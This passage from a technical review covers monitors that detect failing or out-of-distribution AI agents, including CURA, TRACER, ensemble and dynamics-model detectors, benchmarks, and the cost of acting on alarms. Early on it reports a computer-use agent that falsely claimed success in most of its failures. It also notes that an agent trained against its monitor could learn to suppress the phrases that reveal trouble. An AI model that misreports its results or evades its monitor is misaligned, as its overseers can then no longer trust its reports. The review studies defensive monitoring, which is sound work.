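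An observer may be able to detect trouble even when the agent doesn't respond to it properly. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested this on an agent that operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen, typing and clicking. One component checks whether a task is feasible, a second plans it, and a third, the executor, carries it out. All three use the model qwen3.7-plus.

The agent fully solved 290 of 361 tasks. In 64 of its 71 failures, it ended by claiming success. It never used its command for declaring failure, although its reasoning often showed that it was having difficulty. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", and later reported that the task was done.

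The executor's instructions partly explain this silence. They reserve the failure command for unrecoverable errors and tell the executor not to question the earlier feasibility check. That check wrongly approved seven impossible tasks, and in four of them the executor wrote that the task was impossible but deferred to the check. A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure 142 times on the same tasks. Kumar and colleagues see this as a sign that greater capability removed the willingness to admit failure, but the two agents also had different instructions.

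CURA, their monitor, ignores the agent's final report and looks for four kinds of evidence:

- **Effort:** the number of steps and the amount of text the model produces.
- **Reasoning:** phrases such as "not working" or "different approach". The monitor also records a "say-do gap" when the agent announces a new approach but repeats one of its last three actions.
- **Unusual steps:** how far the duration, text length and change on the screen differ from those of successful steps with the same tool.
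- **Unexpected screens:** how far the next screen differs from the prediction of a simple model trained on successful runs.

The first two are behavioural signals in a broad sense, because the agent's reasoning is part of its output. The last two need additional models of normal runs, so CURA is not a purely behavioural monitor.

Failed runs were on average 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so the amount of text alone, measured after the run, separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.802. The combined score reached 0.828, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

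A long run isn't always a bad sign, however. On AGNI's altered tasks, the models that adapted best took on average 1.4 to 2.2 more turns than on the original tasks, while the weakest took less than one extra turn. The extra turns often went into diagnosing the change. Run length can help separate one agent's good runs from its bad ones but still be misleading for comparing different agents.

### An alarm with a certified threshold

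During a run, CURA adds up evidence in a way that lets suspicion fade. At each step, it standardises six signals, including the recent rate of troubled phrases and the lack of new screens, and adds them into a step score S. It then updates a running total W:

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + S(t) − 0.5)

If the first four step scores are 0.2, 1.5, 2.0 and −3.0, CURA's running total goes from 0 to 1.0 to 2.5 and back to 0. It falls whenever the agent's behaviour looks normal again, unlike STAC's running total.

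The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold, which Kumar and colleagues choose with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the false alarms on held-out successful runs and continues only if a count that low would be implausible if the true false-alarm rate were above the chosen limit.

For example, if a threshold gives no false alarms on 29 successful runs, it passes the test for a limit of 10%. A threshold with an actual false-alarm rate of 10% would have a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of giving none, below the permitted 5%. The procedure therefore has at least a 95% chance of choosing a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit. As with conformal calibration, this holds only for new runs that resemble the old ones.

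With a 10% limit, the threshold was about 17. An agent whose steps all scored 1.5 would reach it after 17 steps. The monitor caught 30 of the 71 failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised 19 false alarms on the 290 successes.

On successful runs not used for fitting or calibration, the false-alarm rate was 5.6%. CURA caught 41% of failures, compared with 34% for an alarm based only on the number of steps or the amount of text. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, CURA caught 56%, compared with 47% for the step alarm and 38% for the text alarm. With a limit of 5%, the text alarm did slightly better, catching 27% to CURA's 24%. CURA therefore has an advantage over alarms based on length only when an operator can accept a fair number of false alarms.

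CURA caught 61% of failures in tasks involving several applications, where the agent tends to struggle for a long time. It caught only 22% of failures in the browser and none of the five with documents and the media player. In these browser, document and media player failures, the agent usually finished quickly, did nothing unusual and reported success.

An agent's behaviour can also fail to reveal a mistaken plan. In one document-editing task, the agent smoothly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about style, which would have scored 0.29. When the researchers gave the same executor the right content, it scored 0.99, yet its behaviour looked normal in both runs.

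### Token probabilities and trajectory signals

In a test on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Kumar and colleagues found that several purely behavioural signals distinguished the agent's false claims of success from true ones better than the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. They ran the model on their own computers and could therefore inspect it fully. The agent claimed success 214 times, and 118 of those claims were false. The best score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.687.

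The size of the difference is unclear. For the same agent, the amount of text predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.818 and repeated actions with 0.746, but those figures cover all tasks. They include runs in which the agent admitted failure or ran out of time, which may be easier to recognise than a false claim. The result also comes from one small agent, so it doesn't show that token probabilities are useless in general.

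Token probabilities probably miss some failures even without the distortion that reward training can cause, because they measure how predictable the next words are. An agent that issues the same failed command for the third time can copy it from the earlier text, so every token may be almost certain. A loop can therefore make the agent look more confident even though it has stopped making progress.

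Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, therefore combine token probabilities with signs of repetition and mismatch. Their score is for conversations in which an agent uses tools to help a customer. Each step receives the highest of up to four numbers:

r = max(U, α · repetition, β · tool mismatch, γ · user mismatch)

U is the average surprise, or negative log probability, of the tokens in the agent's or user's words, excluding common function words, numbers and highly predictable tokens. The weights α, β and γ put the other three numbers on a comparable scale.

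To detect repetition, the method compares the agent's message with its recent ones and multiplies two similarities, one for meaning and one for shared words. If the agent looks up a flight to Boston and then a flight to Denver, the similarity in meaning might be 0.9. The messages share "look" and "flight" out of four different content words, for an overlap of 0.5, so the repetition score is 0.45. If the agent looks up the Boston flight twice in the same words, the score is 1. But the overlap ignores pure numbers, so an agent that checks order 4417 and then order 5820 could look stuck even though it is checking different orders.

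Tool mismatch is the difference in meaning between the agent's action and the tool's reply, and user mismatch is the difference in meaning between the agent's message and the customer's answer. Both measures are crude, because a correct reply to a short command can look very different from the command.

TRACER scores a whole conversation by combining its highest step score with the average of its highest few. Suppose one conversation has nine steps that score 0.3 and one that scores 2.0, while every step in a second conversation scores 0.5. Their plain averages are 0.47 and 0.5, so the second would look riskier. If TRACER gives equal weight to the maximum and the average of the top two steps, the first scores 1.58 and the second 0.5. This ranking is often more sensible because a single serious misunderstanding can ruin a conversation.

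TRACER predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81 on simulated airline, retail and telecom conversations with three models. It beat token entropy, stated confidence and two other uncertainty scores in all nine combinations of domain and model. Token entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.65.

The comparison suggests that signals from the whole trajectory add useful information, but it doesn't show how much each signal adds. The main ablations removed either the agent's signals or the user's, but never removed only the token probabilities. Tayebati and colleagues also used other conversations to tune how they combined the signals, and the airline set contains only 50 tasks.

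With Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, TRACER's score crossed its early-warning threshold within the first fifth of the conversation in 97% of failed runs. This figure covers only failures, and a low threshold would also be crossed early in many successful runs. The AUROC in this setting was 0.67. If the warning score ranks runs no better than that, a threshold that flags 97% of failures must also flag at least 31% of successes.

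### Disagreement between repeated runs

Another way to measure uncertainty is to run the same agent on the same task several times and compare its actions. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching and reading several documents. The models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per question. When a model followed at most two, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it followed four or more.

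Scores based on disagreement predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Mehta reports the best of several scores for each model. On a smaller set of questions, disagreement also predicted wrong answers better than asking the model how confident it was, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 compared with 0.48 to 0.55.

Much of the relationship between disagreement and errors comes from difficulty, since hard questions produce more of both. This is not a problem for an operator who only wants to know which answers to check, but it means that disagreement does not specifically indicate an unfamiliar question.

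Agreement between runs can't reveal an error that the agent makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.9, three runs will all give it 73% of the time. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, the models followed at most two different sequences of actions across runs and were usually wrong. For three models, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% or 88% but left about 40% of questions unanswered. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose only from 72% to 73%.

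Repeated runs are often impractical outside a test. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that sampling every step several times multiplies the cost and delay. With ten samples per step, a 50-step task takes 500 model calls instead of 50. Matsnev also notes that most commercial services don't provide token probabilities or hidden states, which rules out many alternatives.

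Side effects are an even bigger obstacle. Mehta's agents only searched and read a fixed collection of documents, so no run could affect another. An agent that books a flight, sends an email or deletes a file can't safely do so ten times to check whether its runs agree. If an operator can copy the environment, the agent can practise in the copies first, but the operator can't copy a customer or a live website in this way.

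Stopping the extra runs early would avoid some of these problems but lose most of the information. Agreement on the second action predicted a correct final answer with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60.

### How much the step number already explains

Matsnev concludes that asking the model for its confidence is the most practical option when an operator has access only to its text. A broader study, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on how much this adds. It followed four models over runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

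The step number is informative because agents still working late in a run are often in trouble. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, 88% of success claims made within ten steps were true, compared with 41% of those made after fifty. The CURA results are therefore stronger for including a step counter as a baseline, which the TRACER comparison lacks.

An agent's confidence can also look well calibrated on average while being wrong at every stage. Suppose an agent always gives itself a 70% chance of success, but the true chance is 90% early in its runs and 50% late in them. With equal numbers of early and late readings, the average is exactly right, although the agent is overconfident late in its runs, when it matters most. Lin, Lan and colleagues found overconfidence late in runs that disappeared when they pooled all steps. They warn that small groups of late runs can also produce such differences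 by chance, and chance accounted for most of the raw effect in their data.

An agent's confidence in each step isn't enough to work out how likely the whole run is to be right. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 36% if errors are independent and 95% if they always occur together. Lin, Lan and colleagues found that an agent's errors are linked along a run, so the true figure also depends on how they are linked.

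A review of 120 papers found no shared collection of agent runs from different fields for comparing such scores. The AUROCs for CURA, TRACER and self-disagreement come from different tasks, models and definitions of failure, so comparing them can't show which signal is best.

### When the model changes

Signals from language-model agents can depend heavily on the model that produced them. CURA detects trouble partly from sixteen fixed English patterns, such as "try again", "tedious" and "start over". These would not match the text of an agent that reasons in another language or writes "that had no effect".

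The two agents that Kumar and colleagues studied failed in different ways. UI-TARS-1.5-7B tended to loop, so returning to earlier screens and repeating actions were among the best signs of failure. The qwen3.7-plus agent rarely looped, but it worked longer on tasks it would fail and then reported success, so the amount of text was the best sign. When the researchers refitted CURA's combined score to the smaller agent, adding the visual signals made the score less accurate than length alone (AUROC 0.768 against 0.784).

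Even when Claude Opus 5 replaced only the planner and the executor stayed the same, the unchanged monitor's false-alarm rate tripled, and its AUROC was 0.717. These runs were probably repeats of tasks that the original agent had failed, so harder tasks may explain part of the change. Whatever the cause, the certified limit on false alarms no longer held, and the operator would have to set a new threshold using successful runs from the new system.

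Further training of the same model can also have this effect. An agent rewarded for avoiding alarms could learn to stop writing "not working" while still making the same mistakes. Kumar and colleagues therefore advise never training an agent against its own monitor.

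## Comparison with detectors that model the environment

The two main alternatives to behavioural signals are monitors that learn how the environment works and disagreement between several versions of the agent's value network, which estimates epistemic uncertainty directly. Engineers have to recalibrate a behavioural monitor whenever they retrain the agent. A monitor that models the environment needs less recalibration, because the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. To replace these alternatives, a behavioural signal has to detect risky or unfamiliar situations about as well as they do, or detect ones that they miss.

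### Disagreement between value networks

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested value disagreement on two tasks. In one, the agent crosses a small grid from a room on the left to a goal in a room on the right. In the other, it lands a spacecraft on a pad. After training, they moved the start, the goal or the pad progressively further from its training position, and labelled every state from the changed tasks as out-of-distribution.

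The value network had ten output branches on top of shared layers. In some versions, each branch learned from a different random sample of about 70% of the data. The uncertainty score was the variance of the ten Q-values, and the alarm threshold was the average score on training data plus one standard deviation. If the scores were normally distributed, this threshold would flag about 16% of familiar states, which is a lot for a monitor that checks every step.

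The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar states detected. On the grid, the branched networks scored from 0.674 for the smallest change to 0.958 for a larger one. On the landing task they reached 0.903. A detector that flags everything would score 0.667 if half the states were unfamiliar, so the networks barely detected the smallest changes but clearly detected the large ones. Uncertainty also rose as the agent's reward fell.

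Dropout sampling did much worse, with F1 scores between 0.020 and 0.738 on the grid and between 0.280 and 0.484 on the landing task. Its scores didn't improve as the changes got larger, and at one point its uncertainty fell sharply even though the agent was doing worse. Sedlmeier and colleagues point to a similar finding for image classifiers. The explanation proposed there was that dropout's samples come from a weakened network and differ too little from each other.

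The case for ensembles is less clear in Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They compared an ensemble with dropout and with DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of whole units. On Cart-Pole, the best AUROC was 0.993 for the ensemble, 0.992 for DropConnect and 0.780 for dropout. On Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, dropout reached 0.727 and the ensemble 0.619.

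These scores are the best of five attempts, and the methods' best scores often come from different alterations of the task. Averaged over the five attempts, the ensemble and DropConnect were almost tied on a Cart-Pole with a longer pole (0.883 and 0.880). On Pong, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro describe the ensemble as better for every kind of image corruption, but DropConnect scored higher on the weaker noise. The ensemble's large advantage was on blurred and pixelated images. They also tested only altered versions in which the agent failed, so the scores can't show whether the methods detect novelty or failure.

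### Predicting what an action will do

A detector that models the environment learns to predict the next state from the current state and the action. It then raises an alarm when reality differs too much from the prediction. The usual point of comparison is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). Each network in its ensemble outputs a probability distribution over next states, and the detector draws several samples from each. As Mittag and colleagues describe it, the score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest sample:

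z(t) = min ‖s(t + 1) − ŝ(t + 1)‖²

Here ŝ(t + 1) is one sampled prediction, and the minimum is taken over all samples from all networks. Suppose the delivery robot drives forward and the samples predict that it will move 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52 metres. If it actually moves 0.50 metres, the score is 0.01² = 0.0001. If it moves 0.40 metres, the score is 0.07² = 0.0049. Using the nearest sample avoids false alarms when the outcome is partly random, because only one sample has to match.

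One-step predictions can miss slow changes. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, therefore also predicted 10 and 20 steps ahead, using past observations but not actions. The longer predictions helped detect slow sensor drift, but a monitor can check a 20-step prediction only 20 steps later.

### A weakened motor

Suppose the delivery robot observes only its position. It drives down a 10-metre corridor, and each "forward" normally moves it 0.50 metres, give or take 0.02. Then its motor weakens, and each "forward" moves it 0.40 metres. The robot has been everywhere in this corridor before, so each observation still looks normal on its own, but the distance between consecutive observations has changed.

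| Signal | Normal motor | Weak motor |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the action probabilities at a given spot | 0.17 nats | 0.17 nats |
| Variance between value networks at a given spot | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Forward moves followed by another forward move | 95% | 96% |
| Bellman error after ten moves | 0 | 2 moves |
| Typical prediction error for one move | 0.02 m | 0.10 m |

As with the freshly waxed floor, the policy and value networks give the same outputs at each position as before, so neither entropy nor value disagreement reveals the fault. The pattern of actions hardly changes, because 25 forward moves look much like 20. The Bellman error reveals the fault because, after ten moves, the robot has 6 metres left instead of 5, so the critic estimates twelve more moves instead of the ten it had forecast, an error of two moves. The environment model can detect the fault after a single move, because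 its prediction error is five times the normal variation.

The contrast is this sharp only because the example has very little noise. The model's own errors can hide a modest fault, even one that harms the agent. In a simulated moon landing, Mittag and colleagues exaggerated all the spacecraft's movements by a fixed factor. PEDM separated faulty from normal steps with an AUROC of 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but only 0.608 when they were 15% too large.

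A weak motor can also push an agent into unusual states. If the robot arrives late at a lift and gets stuck in its doors, its position may be new, and entropy or value disagreement could then rise. Danesh and Fern chose faults that reduce reward without causing an immediate crash, because a crash is easy to detect but by then it is too late to prevent it. In their version of the landing task, changing the engines' power cut the average reward from 213.5 to 81.0.

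### Statistics over a short window

A monitor does not need to predict anything to detect changes in how observations follow each other. DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues developed, takes the last ten values of each part of the observation and computes many statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. It then scores these statistics with an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that repeatedly split the data. Unusual points need fewer splits to separate from the rest, so they get higher scores.

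DEXTER is designed for errors that persist over time, such as a smudge on a lens. The agents were trained with random noise, and the tests changed only how strongly the noise at one step depended on the noise before it. With this noise in the Cart-Pole observations, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93, while PEDM's was 0.51 to 0.62. PEDM usually did better on severe faults, such as strongly scaled commands.

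Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced DEXTER's 794 statistics to two: the window's average, and a similarity between its last value and the earlier ones:

k = s · exp(−d / σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the last value and each earlier one, and s and σ are settings. With s = 1 and σ² = 50, ten positions 0.50 metres apart give d = 71.25 and k = 0.24. Positions 0.40 metres apart give d = 45.6 and k = 0.40, so DEEDEE could detect the weakened motor if such slow progress was rare in training. If the robot often waited for people during training, slow windows would be normal and DEEDEE could miss the fault. A model that also takes the robot's nine "forward" commands as input avoids this problem.

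DEEDEE matched or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 tests with persistent noise. Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE works even though it doesn't measure dependence over time. The average may be enough, because averaging ten readings mostly cancels independent errors but not persistent ones. If each reading is typically off by 1, the average is off by about 0.32 when the errors are independent and by almost 1 when they barely change within the window.

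DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. DEXTER is statistical, but it is also slow to run. In later timings by Mittag and colleagues, it typically took 18 milliseconds to score one step, about 80 times as long as PEDM.

### Comparing scores from the same time step

These tests of DEXTER and DEEDEE, and those by Danesh and Fern, all introduce a fault partway through an episode and compare a detector's scores before and after it. As the delivery robot's reversals near the desks illustrated, a score that rises during every normal episode passes such a test without detecting anything. The matched-time evaluation that Mittag and colleagues use avoids this in four steps:

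1. Run the agent without a fault and record the detector's score at every step.
2. Run it again from the same random seed and introduce a fault, for example at step 167 of 500.
3. Pair each score after the fault with the score from the same step of the normal run: step 300 with step 300, and so on.
4. Compute the AUROC from these two sets of scores only.

Suppose a detector's score rises steadily in every episode and the fault doesn't affect it. Every score after the fault is higher than every score before it, so the before-and-after AUROC is 1. The matched-time AUROC is 0.5, because the scores at any given time are the same with and without the fault.

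The detector that fell from 0.90 to 0.54 measures how quickly similar stretches of an episode diverge. It scored 0.81 on normal runs with an imaginary fault at the usual step. PEDM scored between 0.64 and 0.68 on the same runs, but its result fell only from 0.935 to 0.874, so most of its measured performance was real. Subtracting the score on normal runs would be a poor shortcut because it would lower PEDM's result too far, to less than 0.80.

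Matched runs differ in more than the fault. Once an engine fails, the two spacecraft follow different paths, and one may have landed while the other is still in the air. The comparison therefore includes all the later consequences of the fault, which a monitor could legitimately use.

The published results for DEXTER and DEEDEE give some reason to suspect drift. DEXTER scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on ten dissimilar mild faults, and usually scored lower on the severe versions. DEEDEE's AUROC was identical for the mild and severe versions of a fault in seven of ten cases. If a detector is responding to a fault, its score should normally change when the fault is stronger. However, when Mittag and colleagues ran their own version of DEXTER on normal episodes of other tasks, it showed no significant drift, so the pattern may have another cause.

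Some of the results on behavioural signals may share the flaw:

- **Robot monitors:** Bhardwaj and colleagues compared moments after a failure with normal moments. Moments after a failure tend to come late in a run, so any score that rises over time would benefit, including the entropy of the sampled action chunks.
- **Safety margins in Beamrider:** Grushin and colleagues compared the last steps before a loss with averages over whole episodes. If the game gets harder as it goes on, the margins may shrink whether or not a loss is near.
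- **Whole-run scores:** run length may inflate the results for STAC and TRACER in a similar way.

PEOC's result in CoinRun and the two studies of value disagreement are less exposed to this problem, because their tests compared old levels with new ones rather than early steps with late ones. Even in these tests, an agent that gets stuck in a new level contributes more images from late in an episode. The retry experiments by Du and colleagues avoid the problem because they measured whether the robot completed more tasks.

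### Results by type of fault

In OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in one game, the moon landing. A single deep Q-network flew the spacecraft. The table gives the best detector for each anomaly, its matched-time AUROC and the average number of steps before its alarm. A missed alarm counts as 334 steps, the longest possible delay. "Window statistics" is a detector that uses an approach similar to DEXTER's, and "density" measures how common a state was in normal episodes.

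| Anomaly | Added to | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the readings | recording | window statistics | 0.999 | 0 |
| Readings set to zero at random | recording | window statistics | 0.998 | 1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | recording | window statistics | 0.999 | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | recording | density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Delayed readings | recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
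| Engine control stuck | live run | density | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements exaggerated | live run | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Exaggeration that grows slowly | live run | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Exaggeration only when the main engine fires | live run | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

PEDM had the highest average score, 0.874, and was best at detecting changed dynamics. The density detector did best on the stuck engine control, even though it ignores actions, because the fault soon carried the spacecraft into unusual states. Every detector struggled with delayed readings, since a delayed reading is a normal reading from a few steps earlier.

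PEDM raised its alarms extremely late, and it raised none when only the main engine was affected. This was because its threshold was the highest score on any held-out normal step, and faulty steps often scored higher than their normal counterparts but still below that threshold. When all movements were exaggerated, window statistics raised an alarm after 27 steps, with an AUROC only slightly below PEDM's (0.899 against 0.927), so an operator would probably prefer window statistics for that fault.

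### A follow-up on six environments

The follow-up covers fifteen detectors and six simulated environments, with ten separately trained agents in each environment. Mittag and colleagues set out to test an idea from physics, the irreversibility of transitions. Their detector, ACTI, has a forward model that predicts the next state and a reverse model that infers the previous state from the next one. It compares the probabilities the two models assign to each transition. They hoped that steps hard to predict in one direction would also be hard to predict in the other, so the difficulty would cancel out and leave only the real anomalies.

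ACTI had the highest AUROC of the fifteen, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. But a control version with only the forward model scored 0.002 higher than ACTI, a difference that was not statistically significant, and raised its alarms about two steps sooner. The reverse model therefore showed no benefit in this experiment, and the researchers recommend the control.

Simpler choices explain more of the result. For faults of medium strength, averaging the score over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040. Comparing each score with the normal range for that time step added 0.009 and raised the alarm 16 steps earlier. A behavioural monitor could adopt both with almost no extra computation.

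Giving the models the agent's action produced a gain of only 0.010, compared with an apparent 0.09 in an early trial with one agent and before-and-after scoring. The agents almost always choose the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information beyond the state. The delivery robot's commands would be more informative if, at the same spot, it sometimes waits and sometimes drives.

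The 0.958 figure covers only the four anomalies that the researchers could vary reliably in all six environments: noise, zeroed readings, a sudden shift and a stuck control. Three of these were nearly solved in the first benchmark. On the moon-landing task, ACTI scored 0.805 for exaggerated movements, 0.724 when the exaggeration grew slowly and about 0.68 for delayed readings.

The test most similar to a weakened motor made movements smaller only after certain actions. In Acrobot, where a two-jointed arm swings itself upright, no detector scored above 0.645. In a simplified Breakout, ACTI scored 0.894 and PEDM 0.600. The other four environments didn't pass the researchers' checks for this fault. Environment models should be best suited to this type of fault, but the results are mixed and come from only two environments.

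### What the benchmarks leave untested

None of the detectors in either benchmark uses an agent's action probabilities, Q-values or critic. The one called "ensemble disagreement" compares models of the environment, not value networks. The detector closest to using a behavioural signal measures how unusual the combination of state and chosen action is. It ranked tenth of fifteen in the follow-up, with an AUROC of 0.862, but this score doesn't separate the action's contribution from the state's.

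The researchers could not have used entropy, because these agents output Q-values or a single action instead of probabilities. But they could have tested the gap between Q-values or the Bellman error. The agents for the three walking and running tasks learned with TD3, which trains two critics, so the researchers could also have measured disagreement between the critics without further training.

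Adding such signals to the benchmarks would require new runs for five of the nine anomalies, because the researchers altered those recordings after the runs had finished. The agent never received the noisy or delayed readings, so it acted exactly as in the normal run, and a monitor that watches only actions would have nothing to detect. A fair test would have to feed the altered readings to the agent while it acts.

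PEOC's 0.63 in CoinRun and ACTI's 0.958 come from tests too different to compare. It is unknown whether behavioural signals perform worse than environment models on the same faults, or by how much. It is also unknown whether combining the two approaches would help with faults that environment models tend to miss, such as delayed readings.

The labels could also put behavioural signals at a disadvantage. Both benchmarks count every step after the fault as abnormal, even if the fault does no harm. If a weak motor delays a parcel by a few seconds, a monitor that raises no alarm would lose points, although many operators would not want an alarm.

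Lin and colleagues detected attacks on Atari agents by comparing the policy's choices on the predicted and the real observation, which suggests one way to combine the approaches. Being 10 centimetres short of the predicted position hardly changes what the delivery robot does in the middle of a corridor, but at the top of the stairs it could affect whether the robot turns or drives on. Neither benchmark includes a detector of this kind.

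## Whether acting on an alarm helps

Most of the tests so far measured how well a signal separates normal situations from abnormal ones. An operator also needs to know whether acting on an alarm leads to a better result than ignoring it. A correct alarm comes too late to help if the delivery robot has already dropped its parcel down the stairwell, and a false alarm ruins a good run if it sends the robot back to the start when it was two moves from the right desk.

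### Replaying a robot's failures

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this directly with simulated robot arms. While a robot worked on a task, they saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. They later restored saved states and tried two responses. In one, the robot carried on. In the other, it went through a fixed recovery routine of 20 or 30 steps, in which it froze, sometimes lowered and opened its gripper, and drew back its arm before the policy took over again.

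Small random disturbances to the arm made the replays differ, so the researchers ran each combination of state and response 4 to 16 times, for a total of 128,340 replays. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

OpenVLA-OFT, an imitation-trained policy, failed 66 of 481 altered tabletop tasks. Only 14 of the failed runs contained a state from which carrying on would probably have worked, and the last such state typically came at step 44 of 220. When the recovery routine was also an option, 34 runs contained a state from which at least one of the two responses would probably have worked. In the other 32, neither response was likely to work from any saved state, so even a very early alarm would have been little use.

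The routine didn't help in every case. With the policy π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable using the routine, and the same number were recoverable by carrying on. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its actions, 41 of 87 failures were recoverable using the routine and 51 by carrying on. Whether a robot can recover therefore depends on the response as well as on the robot's state.

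### The break-even false-alarm rate

An early alarm can save time even when an attempt can no longer succeed, because the operator can stop the robot, reset it and start again without waiting for the attempt to end. But a false alarm leads to an unnecessary reset.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weigh the two by measuring everything in resets. Each step counts as c resets, and C is the average total, steps and resets combined, for completing a task if nobody intervenes. A share p of attempts fail, and the monitor detects a share d of those.

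Suppose a failing attempt would last T steps and the alarm comes at step t. The robot needs a reset and a new attempt either way, so stopping at the alarm saves only the remaining steps, worth c(T − t). Averaged over all attempts, the saving is p · d · c(T − t).

A false alarm at step u interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded at step S. It adds a reset and a new attempt, 1 + C, but saves the steps that remained, c(S − u). If a share f of successful attempts set off false alarms, the average loss is (1 − p) · f · [1 + C − c(S − u)]. The saving and the loss are equal at the break-even rate:

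f* = p / (1 − p) · d · c(T − t) / [1 + C − c(S − u)]

The numbers in this example are invented. The delivery robot fails 10% of its attempts. A failed attempt takes 220 steps and a successful one takes 110. A full 220-step attempt carries the same penalty as a reset, so c is 1/220. The monitor detects every failure, and all its alarms, including false ones, come at step 0.

A success uses 0.5 units and a failure uses 2, half for the steps and half for the reset. On average there are 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 failures before each success, so C is 0.5 + 0.11 × 2 = 0.72. A correct alarm saves 1 unit, and a false alarm wastes 1 + 0.72 − 0.5 = 1.22. The break-even rate is 0.11 × 1 / 1.22, or about 9%. In 1,000 attempts, 100 correct alarms save as much as 82 false alarms waste.

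With these values, the formula simplifies to p / (1 + p), so the break-even rate falls almost in proportion to the failure rate. The last column of the table shows the results if the monitor detects failures only at step 110.

| Attempts that fail | Break-even rate, immediate detection | Break-even rate, detection at step 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

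An operator who improves the robot also needs a better monitor. With a 5% false-alarm rate, acting on alarms helps when the robot fails one attempt in ten, but not when it fails only one in a hundred.

### Good detectors that cost more than they save

The limits were tighter in the experiment because Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the penalty for a typical successful run at only a tenth of the penalty for a reset. A failed run therefore wasted little, so even a detector that caught every failure immediately could raise false alarms on only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs and still help.

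Real monitors did worse. One counted the steps since the robot's arm last moved noticeably. With OpenVLA-OFT it caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133, so acting on its alarms could help only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 1.0%. The actual rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had tuned the monitor for 5%. Each completed task took about 0.08 more resets than if nobody had intervened. Acting on the alarms was still worse than not intervening when the researchers valued a successful run at half a reset, as in the illustration.

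The researchers tested five monitors, each on up to four sets of runs, for 15 combinations in all. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on five common measures of detection and timing. But acting on the alarms did not reliably lower the cost of completing a task in any of the 15 combinations. The tests overlap, so these counts are not independent evidence.

Run length accounts for part of the high AUROC of the monitor that tracked arm movement. Every failure lasted until the 220-step limit, so a detector that only counted steps had a perfect AUROC of 1. Correcting for run length lowered the arm-movement monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637. Thresholds also carried over badly to new runs. A version of SAFE tuned for 5% false alarms raised false alarms on 26.5% of held-out successes.

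Random alarms are a weak baseline here, although random requests for help were hard to beat in CoinRun. Even a monitor whose score the researchers had deliberately reversed beat random alarms on all four sets of runs. A rule that stopped every run still going at step 168, whatever the robot was doing, did far better than the arm-movement monitor.

How much these results count against monitors depends on how much harm a failure does. In these simulations, a failure only lost time. If each failure in the illustration also did damage equivalent to ten resets, and an immediate alarm prevented it, the break-even rate would rise from 9% to 52%, and an operator could accept a monitor that raises false alarms very often.

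Acting on an alarm is also more likely to help when failures are common and the response causes little disruption. On weakened policies, one kind of monitor lowered costs in three of six tests. Responding to alarms with the recovery routine instead of a reset made their extra cost 3 to 13 times smaller, but still did not reliably produce a net saving. Du and colleagues' success fits this pattern, since their robots often failed and only had to withdraw an arm before trying again.

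### Accurate warnings that make agents worse

An interruption can also turn a success into a failure, and language-model agents seem especially prone to this. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict from an agent's steps whether its run would fail. On tasks not used in training, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's next input.

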